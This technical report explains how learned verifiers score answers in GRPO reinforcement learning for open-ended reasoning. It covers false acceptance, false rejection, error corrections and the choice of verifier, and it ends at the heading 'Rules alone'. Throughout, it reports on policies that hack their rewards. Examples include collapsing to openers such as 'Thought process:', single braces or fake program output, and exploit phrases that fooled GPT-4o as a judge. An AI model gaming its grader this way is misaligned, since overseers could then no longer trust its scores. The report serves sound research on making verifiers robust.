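# Making learned reward verifiers resistant to exploitation in reinforcement learning for open-ended reasoning

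## How a learned verifier supplies the reward, and what exploiting it means

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, answers questions, its answers are scored, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A short program can score arithmetic or code, but no such program exists for a medical explanation or a proof in ordinary prose. For these, developers often use a second language model, called a learned verifier, whose judgement of each answer becomes the reward. The policy then gets better at producing whatever the verifier accepts, which usually means better answers.

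Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which the policy exploited its verifier. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained little more than openers such as "Thought process:". The verifier, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these openers correct, so training reinforced them.

### One training step

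The usual algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A step starts with a question, to which the policy writes a group of different answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model this way, each group held 16 answers and each step covered 32 questions, according to Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The verifier gives every answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. GRPO then measures each answer against the rest of its group:

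$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $m$ is the mean reward in its group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clip caps how much a single update can gain by shifting an answer's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the policy, but neither limit depends on whether the answer is right.

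If a verifier makes no mistakes on a group of eight answers, two of them right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Changing a single verdict would change all of these advantages.

| Verdicts on the eight answers | Right answers accepted | The misjudged answer | Wrong answers rejected |
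|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | +1.73 each (two) | none | −0.58 each (six) |
| One wrong answer accepted | +1.29 each (two) | +1.29 | −0.77 each (five) |
| One right answer refused | +2.65 (one) | −0.38 | −0.38 each (six) |

The falsely accepted answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as that of the right answers. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, so the other seven answers' advantages fall. The two right answers lose a quarter of their reinforcement, and the five remaining wrong answers are penalized more, including any that were nearly right. If the verifier instead rejects a right answer, the policy learns to avoid that answer, but the other right answer is reinforced more strongly than before and no wrong answer is reinforced.

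A false acceptance does the most harm on hard questions. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with yes-or-no rewards, and there is no right answer to compete with it. If all eight answers use the same trick and the verifier accepts them all, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Only the penalty on drift can then move the model away from the trick in that step.

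The figures above divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-update rules, notes that the estimate depends on this convention. Dividing by one less than the group size changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54, but the pattern stays the same. Whether to divide by the standard deviation at all matters more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the division favours questions on which nearly all the answers got the same verdict. A hard question on which the only accepted answer is a trick fits this description. Some variants of GRPO drop the division, which gives less weight to that trick but also to a rare right answer on a hard question, which may be the most useful answer in the batch.

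### Why rules run out

A rule-based verifier uses fixed rules to compare an answer with a stored reference, which works well when the answer is a number written in a set format, such as inside a box. Guo and colleagues asked for maths answers in that form and checked code by running it against test cases. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. They acknowledged that this approach is limited because a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

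Single numerical answers are also less common in real exams than in the standard benchmarks. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that only 60.3% of the maths exam problems they studied had a single-term numerical answer that rules could check. Across a wider range of subjects, the share was 45.4%. The reference answers in their school maths data averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH, two widely used maths benchmarks.

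Short answers are also hard to check, because people can write the same answer in many ways. "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", and in geometry 0.5π equals 90°. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers on maths and found that they almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of right ones on average. They rejected right answers more often when stronger models wrote them. On general science questions, the rules rejected more than 40% of right answers.

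Better-written rules would fix some of these failures in maths, but they would help much less elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent rewrites, so a better configuration can prevent many of these wrong rejections. A medical answer, however, may say "heart attack" where the reference has "myocardial infarction", or give the diagnosis halfway through a paragraph of reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) argue that this kind of variation makes complete and accurate rules hard to write. A proof has no final answer to compare, so the argument itself must be checked. Proof checkers such as Lean can do this for proofs in a formal language, but, as Gupta and Joshi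 point out, they certify only a proof of the formal statement, which may not capture the intended problem.

The difference also affects training. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with the two kinds of reward and found that a strong learned verifier mattered most when the training answers were hard to check.

### The kinds of verifier

Most learned verifiers for reasoning still rely on a reference answer. A generative verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then writes a verdict, often after some reasoning. Zhao and colleagues convert a YES to a reward of 1 and a NO to 0. Su and colleagues also tried a reward that varies between 0 and 1 with the verifier's confidence, so a confident acceptance gives a reward close to 1 and a confident rejection gives one close to 0.

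A reference answer makes verification far easier. Su and colleagues argue that judging an answer without one is as hard as finding the first mistake in it. In their tests with expert-written references, two quite different models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed almost perfectly. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was above 0.86 on maths and above 0.88 on college-level questions. This agreement is reassuring only about ordinary answers, since Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also accepted "Thought process:" in the collapsed run.

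A discriminative verifier outputs a verdict or score without writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues give the example of xVerify, a family of small models trained to judge whether an answer matches its reference. Papers differ on where to draw the line between discriminative and generative verifiers, and Su and colleagues call theirs generative even though it writes only a 0 or a 1. A hybrid verifier applies rules first and sends only the answers they reject to a learned verifier, so the learned verifier affects the reward only where the rules are weakest.

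For a question with no single right answer, a rubric grader checks the response against a weighted list of criteria written for that question. One criterion might be whether advice about chest pain tells the reader to seek emergency care.

The scalar reward model predates these other learned verifiers. It is a language model with an extra output that produces one number, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. It needs no reference answer, and nothing ensures that its score reflects correctness. Guo and colleagues used such models for general helpfulness in DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because training with them for longer risked reward hacking.

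### Errors, exploits and the two rewards

A learned verifier's errors are defined by comparison with a perfect verifier. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the learned verifier rewards, such as a lone colon. A false rejection is a right answer that it does not reward, such as "0.5" where the reference has "1/2". The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that earn reward, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that do not. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives a summary figure known as J. These definitions assume agreement on what "right" means. Gupta and Joshi observe that this is already a design choice, since a correct final answer reached through broken steps counts as a false acceptance if the aim is sound reasoning.

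Error rates don't show whether the errors follow a pattern, which matters more for training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random when it depends on nothing about the question or the answer except whether the answer is right. For example, a verifier that flips a randomly chosen fifth of its verdicts makes random errors. The policy has nothing to learn from these errors, and their rate stays constant through training. Systematic errors depend on some other feature of the question or the answer, and their rate can change as the policy learns to produce or avoid that feature.

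To study this, Egashira and colleagues took arithmetic problems, which can be checked perfectly, and planted errors in the verifier. One version rejected every correct answer written in English, a systematic false rejection that policies got around by answering in Chinese. Other versions accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text and present a made-up number as the program's output. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

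An exploit is a kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts and that the policy can learn to produce. A wrong reference answer to one question is a systematic error but not an exploit, because it gives the policy no trick that works on other questions. A string of symbols that would fool the verifier is harmless in a run where the policy never writes it.

During a run, exploitation appears as a gap between the training reward, which the verifier assigns, and the oracle reward, which scores the same answers with a more trusted check that is not used in the updates. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as that check, sampling 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. With a generative verifier they had fine-tuned themselves, the two rewards moved together until about iteration 450. Then the training reward rose sharply and the oracle reward dropped, because the policy had begun to answer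 with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

GPT-4o is an imperfect oracle. It agreed closely with human annotators in Huang and colleagues' comparison (a kappa of 0.93), but Zhao and colleagues got it to accept "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of GSM8K questions. It caught the "{" exploit but might well have missed a different one.

### Where errors enter

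Sometimes a bad verdict comes from a faulty stored reference answer rather than the verifier's own judgement. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model's failed answers as deliberately wrong labels, but 16.4% of them were correct because the original references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

Answer extraction, the step that picks out the final answer from the response, is another source of error. A program that looks for a boxed answer will miss a correct one written in the last sentence. According to the same survey, the extraction method alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points, and whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one checker's failures on inputs it was supposed to handle.

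The remaining source of error is the verifier itself. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, one learned verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The remedy depends on the source of the error. If the reference answer is wrong, a more capable verifier that compares answers with it faithfully will reward the wrong answer more reliably. Gupta and Joshi add that errors can also arise when the policy has access that lets it alter the verifier or its surroundings, which mostly concerns coding agents that can edit their own tests.

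### From preference models to verifiers

Concern about learned rewards predates reasoning models, and the standard measurement of their over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking both scores. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell, as would be predicted by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning as $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point),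 $\alpha$ captures the early gain, and $\beta$ captures how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Larger proxies and more training data softened the decline, but a penalty on KL divergence did little more than stopping the run early would have done.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since provided one. In its model, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the divergence allowed. Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the gain slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the divergence worth allowing and raises the gain by about 40%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies fitted the law closely.

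These results concern scalar scores learned from preferences. A verifier for reasoning typically compares an answer with a reference and returns yes or no. Gupta and Joshi remark that people often treat this reward as exact, which nobody did with preference models. Its failures also look different. Gao and colleagues measured a smooth decline that they could predict from the size of the proxy, whereas Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse completely under a verifier whose false acceptance rate was very low at the start.

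It is less clear whether stronger policies exploit a learned reward more. Gao and colleagues tried two policy sizes and found that the larger did not over-optimise more than the smaller. Huang and colleagues suspect that policy strength does matter for verifiers. One verifier they used, an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model, showed no sign of being hacked during reinforcement learning, yet accepted planted nonsense at high rates when they tested it directly. They guess that the policy was too weak to discover what the verifier would wrongly accept. If so, the absence of hacking with one policy is poor evidence of how the same verifier will hold up against a stronger one.

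## Balancing false acceptance against false rejection

Developers can usually make a learned verifier stricter by raising the score an answer needs to be accepted or by instructing it to reject anything doubtful. A stricter verifier rewards fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. The best balance depends mainly on how often the policy is already right and on whether the wrong answers the verifier accepts share a feature that the policy can learn to reproduce.

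### What random errors do to the reward

Let $a$ be the false acceptance rate and $b$ the false rejection rate. If errors are random, a wrong answer earns an expected reward of $a$, and a right answer earns $1-b$. If $t_i$ is the true reward of answer $i$ (1 when it is right, 0 when it is wrong), one formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i] = a + (1-a-b)\,t_i = a + J\,t_i$$

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward $m$. When a share $x$ of the group's answers is right, that average has an expected value of $a + Jx$, so

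$$\mathbb{E}[r_i - m] = J\,(t_i - x)$$

The term $a$ cancels because it raises the expected reward of every answer equally, which leaves the result a perfect verifier would give, multiplied by $J$. If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.2, then $J$ is 0.7, so right answers still have expected rewards above the average and wrong answers below it, but only 70% as far from it as with a perfect verifier.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second effect. The verifier accepts a share $q = a + Jx$ of all answers, and in a large group the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average distance between the advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one, called the advantage gap here, is then

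$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The denominator is largest when the verifier accepts half of the answers. A model can therefore learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same $J$, depending on what share of answers each one accepts.

### When J is positive, zero or negative

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict the course of training. In their simplest model, the policy gives either a right or a wrong answer to a question, and the share of right answers changes over time as

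$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, right answers gain ground until they take over. Below zero, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse. At zero there is no systematic movement either way. A verifier that accepts everything has a $J$ of zero, and so does one that rejects everything.

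The factor $x^2(1-x)^2$ makes learning slow on questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right, and a policy that never gives a right answer cannot start learning. The model implies that random errors change how fast the policy improves but not its final performance. With a $J$ of 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test suites' verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, and each run made two passes through the data. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

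| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results clearly show the predicted boundary at $J = 0$. Of the two settings with $J = 0.3$, the one with a verifier whose only errors were false acceptances produced the worse policy, by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues connect this to their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite. As accuracy approaches 100%, the remaining error should shrink like $1/t^2$ if the verifier never rejects a right answer and only like $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

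The advantage gap explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy, the verifier with only false rejections accepts about 4% of answers and has a gap of 1.56, while the verifier with only false acceptances accepts about 74% and has a gap of 0.68. The gaps are equal at 50% accuracy, and above that the verifier with only false acceptances has the larger gap. No policy in this experiment exceeded 21% accuracy, so false acceptance narrowed the gap more than false rejection throughout.

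The formula assumes large groups, and the strict verifier has less of an advantage when groups are small. If it accepts 4% of answers, nearly three-quarters of groups of eight will contain no accepted answer and so provide no training signal.

Egashira and colleagues made a similar comparison on arithmetic, where accuracy rose from about 20% to around 90%. They tested one verifier with a 50% false acceptance rate and no false rejections, and another with the reverse, so $J$ was 0.5 for both. The policy trained from OLMo3-7B reached 87.4% with false acceptances and 80.0% with false rejections, against 93.5% with a clean verifier. This fits the reversal at high accuracy. The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base do not, since it reached 82.2% with false acceptances and 84.1% with false rejections, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. So neither kind of random error is always worse at equal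 $J$.

### A strict verifier and a lenient one

Suppose a developer must choose between verifier A, which accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, and verifier B, which accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. B has the higher $J$. The table shows each verifier's results on 1,000 answers from each of two policies, one that is right 10% of the time and one that is right half the time.

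| | Strict verifier A | Lenient verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| **10% of answers right** | | |
| Right answers rewarded | 70 | 95 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 18 | 180 |
| Share of rewards that go to right answers | 80% | 35% |
| Advantage gap | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| **50% of answers right** | | |
| Right answers rewarded | 350 | 475 |
| Wrong answers rewarded | 10 | 100 |
| Share of rewards that go to right answers | 97% | 83% |
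| Advantage gap | 1.42 | 1.52 |

A verifier's precision is the share of its rewards that go to right answers. Unlike $J$, precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. B's precision is 35% on hard questions. Wrong answers outnumber right ones nine to one there, so even with a modest false acceptance rate, B rewards more wrong answers than right ones.

A policy can still learn from B, even though 65% of the rewards go to wrong answers, because B rejects 720 of the 900 wrong answers. If B's errors are random, it rejects any given kind of wrong answer 80% of the time and right answers only 5% of the time, so on average the update still favours right answers.

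The choice of verifier should be based on $J$ when the errors are close to random and the policy is already right fairly often. In this example, the advantage gaps cross when about 40% of answers are right, and above that level the policy learns faster with B. If the training method subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, only $J$ matters, so the policy learns faster with B at every level of accuracy.

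Developers should choose between verifiers by precision when right answers are rare, or when the accepted wrong answers might have something in common. If B's 180 undeserved rewards all went to answers with the same opening phrase, B would accept wrong answers with that phrase far more than 20% of the time. The policy would then learn to use the phrase, and B's overall false acceptance rate would rise above 20%.

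### Where random errors do more than slow training

When training includes a KL penalty on drift from the starting model, random errors affect where the policy settles as well as how fast it learns. Rad and colleagues show that the policy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance, and that a smaller $J$ weakens the effect of the reward. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the policy then settles at a strictly lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

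The loss varies widely between models. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several small models on the MATH benchmark with a false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false rejection rate of 0.4 ($J = 0.3$). Qwen3-4B ended at 24.9%, against 52.2% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. Part of the loss may come from the training set-up, which left out GRPO's usual clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points in a short test.

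Extra computation doesn't reliably make up for noisy rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the accuracy gap between training with noisy and clean rewards persisted even when much more computation was spent on generating additional answers per question.

Other experiments found much more tolerance for incorrect rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flipped rewards on only 30% of the questions. That corresponds to a $J$ of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

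How the errors fall within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems, each with three tests, and compared several ways of flipping the test results. In their main experiment, they flipped the results of a whole group at once. With up to 20% of groups flipped, scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run, though the margin of error at 20% would allow a loss of nearly 3 points. At 30%, they stayed within about 2 points. At 40%, the best score fell from 90.0% to 81.7%.

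Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage but keeps their relative sizes. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantages are $(1-2p)$ times the clean ones, so most of the information remains. Flipping the rewards of individual answers changes the ranking within the group. At a flip rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues recorded a best score of 89.1% when flipping whole groups, 86.4% when flipping each answer independently, and 85.4% when flipping each test result independently. The last two figures each come from two runs. All three settings have the same error rates and therefore the same $J$, so $J$ does not fully describe even random errors.

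Real verifier errors probably lie between these cases. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers, although some of that correlation may only reflect how hard each question was.

### Errors that the policy can learn

The policy cannot influence the error rate in any of these experiments, but it can influence how often the systematic errors that Egashira and colleagues planted occur. Their questions were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions per step.

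The outcomes were delay, plateau or collapse. Systematic false rejections mostly caused delay. In one test, the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. Both models learned to avoid that formatting and finished within a point of the scores they reached without verifier errors.

The rule against English, which led Qwen to answer in Chinese, was much harsher because the verifier at first rejected nearly every correct answer. OLMo got around the rule differently, by adding repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then improved, because the verifier still rewarded only correct answers. False rejections do more harm when the policy cannot avoid them. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, training gives the policy no useful signal for improving in that subject.

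Plateaus came from false acceptances that were compatible with good work. One verifier accepted any answer within 10% of the true value. By about step 50 it was accepting almost everything, so nearly all the rewards in a group were equal and the advantages vanished. Qwen plateaued at 69.2% and OLMo at 54.3%. The policies had learned to get close, but the reward did not encourage them to get the sum exactly right.

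Training collapsed when the accepted feature tended to appear in bad answers, as "python" did. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's conditional advantage as the average advantage that answers containing the feature would have received from a perfect verifier. It is positive when those answers are better on average than the others in their groups, and negative when they are worse.

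They then trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase that the verifier accepted | Share of starting answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
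| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The phrase "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. "To the result" appeared in correct working, so rewarding it stalled progress without destroying the policy's ability to do arithmetic. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rare enough that the policy learned to answer correctly first, and the phrase disappeared. Exposure to a pattern is therefore the product of its frequency in the starting policy and the chance that the verifier accepts it.

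A further test weakens the case for judging a verifier by its starting error rates. Egashira and colleagues made the 10% margin one-sided, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the true value or only below it. This verifier made fewer false acceptances at the start than the two-sided one but produced worse policies, apparently because it pushed them towards consistent overestimation or underestimation.

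$J$ can be misleading in the same way. The verifier that rejected English answers started with a $J$ close to zero, but its policies recovered. The verifier that accepted "python" started with a $J$ close to 1, because the word was rare and the verifier rejected no correct answers, but its policies collapsed.

An exploit also has to be reliable. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited it and training was nearly normal, because a right answer always earned the reward and the trick earned it only half the time. In the main experiments the trick always worked, and regularly mixing in a trusted check was the only thing Egashira and colleagues tried that prevented the collapse.

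### The same wrong answer on many questions

An error rate also doesn't show how many questions the same trick works on. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this factor in a workshop paper, *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication questions. Their verifier accepted the right answer to each question and exactly one wrong one, so the number of errors was fixed. They varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

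The model ended at 97.4% accuracy when each question had its own accepted wrong answer, but at 84.0% when all 64 questions shared the same one. Before training, wrong answers accounted for an average of 12.8% of the probability of earning a reward. After training, they accounted for 2.5% in the first case and 16.0% in the second.

This happens because all the questions share the same model parameters. If a wrong answer earns reward on one question, the update makes it slightly more likely on the others too, and training then makes it less likely wherever the verifier rejects it. Training therefore counteracts a wrong answer on almost every question if the verifier accepts it on only one, but never does so if the verifier accepts it on all of them. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each question its own copy of the model, and the number of questions sharing the wrong answer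 no longer made a difference.

Two repairs that remove the same number of verifier errors can lead to very different final accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two such repairs on a verifier that accepted one wrong answer shared by all the questions and a different wrong answer for each question. Removing the shared answer gave a final accuracy of 98.7%, while removing the separate ones gave 90.9%. With a larger learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points. The verifier's reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so the training reward would not have shown which repair was better.

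These results come from a model far smaller than any language model in use, and they were unstable. When all the questions shared a wrong answer, the ten runs ended with between 2% and 56% of rewarded probability on it, and the learning rate could determine whether training suppressed or amplified an error. Li and colleagues offer the mechanism only as a hypothesis about larger models, but it would help explain why an opener such as "Thought process:" is so dangerous, because a verifier that accepts it on one question is likely to accept it on thousands.

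### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows both error rates, simple algebra can undo random errors on average. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i - a}{1-a-b}$$

Substituting $a + Jt_i$ for the expected reward shows that the expected value of $\hat r_i$ is $t_i$, the true reward. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this adjustment the backward correction. However, it also increases random variation in the rewards. When $J$ is 0.1, the correction multiplies every difference between rewards by ten, including differences caused by errors.

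Subtracting $a$ in the correction has no effect, because subtracting the group average would have removed it anyway. In a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction therefore only divides every advantage by $J$. This amounts to taking larger steps and giving the reward more weight against the KL penalty. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in the learning rate.

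Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any rescaling of them. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without noise.

The error rates were estimated on a held-out 20% of the training questions, all with known correct answers. Half of those answers were corrupted by changing numbers or adding bugs, which gave 747 right and 747 wrong examples on GSM8K. Small models were then trained with existing reward models as verifiers. Llama-3.2-1B improved the most, from 52.5% to 59.2% accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B gained a little over 2 points with each of two verifiers, and gains on code were at most 1.5 points.

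With standard GRPO, correcting the reward without adjusting the standard deviation should leave the update unchanged. But in one test, El Mansouri and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%, while the full correction raised accuracy to 79.1%. This unexpected drop of nearly 4 points suggests that chance or implementation details can matter as much as the correction, which casts some doubt on the smaller gains.

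Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false rejection rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a system can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that the rules reject to a small learned verifier. When the planted false rejections depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

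Both corrections rely on average error rates, which are not very informative when errors are tied to particular questions. Gupta and Joshi describe how Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with plausible wrong ones. Their survey says these were the model's own mistakes, while Egashira and colleagues say they came from another language model. Accuracy fell further as Zhu and Kang replaced more references, with the average loss across five maths benchmarks rising from 1.5 points at 10% replacement to 9.8 points at 100%. Only rechecking the labels helped; the forward correction did not, even when they supplied the true error rates.

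If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, the verifier is reliable on most questions and needs no correction there. On the rest, it rejects every right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model may already tend to give. Rescaling all the rewards by the same factor cannot make the verifier reliable on those questions. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either correction against an error the policy could exploit.

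### Whether to favour precision or J

Gupta and Joshi list the choice between prioritising precision and maximising $J$ as an open disagreement, attributing the first position to Plesner and colleagues and the second to Rad and colleagues. The two positions are now closer than this suggests. In their revised text, Plesner and colleagues no longer recommend prioritising precision, and Rad and colleagues warn that false acceptances are especially dangerous.

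Plesner and colleagues explain that their experiment with unequal error rates could not have shown whether false acceptance and false rejection affect training differently. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn every passed test into a failure, and another decided whether to turn every failure into a pass. If only one of these happened, all the rewards in the group became equal and the policy learned nothing from that group. If both happened, the rewards were reversed. Swapping the two error rates leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged, so the experiment's design treats the two errors alike.

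Their runs with learned verifiers are more informative, although they tried each verifier only once. Each verifier was a Qwen3 model that predicted whether the policy's code would pass each test, and its predictions were used as the reward. With the 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's best score was 87.1%, against 90.0% with real tests. With the 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the verifier's reward kept rising.

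Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of right answers, so high recognition wasn't enough for training to succeed. The smaller verifier had lower precision, which suggests that precision matters, but its low precision may have been partly a result of the failed training. Each verifier judged only the answers of the policy it had trained, and a policy that gets worse produces more wrong answers, which lowers precision even if the verifier hasn't changed.

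The results for the two reward models that El Mansouri and colleagues used are hard to reconcile with either rule. In their calibration test, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a $J$ of 0.59. The other, a Llama-based model, accepted 21.6% and rejected 32.4%, for a $J$ of 0.46. AceMath had a higher $J$ and far fewer false acceptances, but without correction it produced the worse policy in all three comparisons, by between 2 and 11 points.

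One possible reason is that the wrong answers in the calibration test were right answers with altered numbers, which may look quite different from a policy's real mistakes. Neither precision nor $J$ helps much in choosing a verifier if it is measured on answers unlike those the policy produces.

A verifier with low precision can still improve training. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool-based verifier whose acceptances were right only 25% to 39% of the time. It improved training when its verdicts gave some of the policy's answers extra weight in a vote, but harmed training when they decided outright which answers counted.

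The evidence supports first using $J$ to exclude verifiers that are close to guessing. If $J$ is near zero on the policy's own answers, more training is unlikely to help, although the recovery from the rule against English shows that this test can overstate the harm of false rejections. Among verifiers with a clearly positive $J$, precision should carry more weight at the start of training on hard questions, when right answers are scarce and the policy can get most of its rewards by repeating one trick.

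Strictness is harder to justify if the verifier rejects the correct answers that the policy most needs to learn from. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without reference answers, rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% on the easiest. An average false rejection rate would hide this difference, and making such a verifier stricter could remove the little signal that hard problems provide. Recovering wrongly rejected answers can also improve the final policy, so strictness can hurt training even when the verifier can't be exploited.

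The balance should shift as training goes on. In the worked example, B's precision rises from 35% to 83% as the policy's accuracy goes from 10% to 50%, with no change in the verifier. A developer who began with A could then reasonably switch to B, provided that B's false acceptance rate on the policy's latest answers is still close to 20%. If that rate has risen, the policy may have learned to produce wrong answers that B accepts, and B's original $J$ no longer applies.

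## Choosing the kind of verifier

Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while learned verifiers more often err by accepting wrong ones, although Gupta and Joshi list exceptions to both patterns. Choosing a kind of verifier therefore largely means choosing which kind of error to train on. Some learned verifiers are also much easier to exploit than others, and accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts which ones. Huang and colleagues made the fullest comparison, training the same policy with rules alone and with several learned verifiers run after the rules.

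### Rules alone

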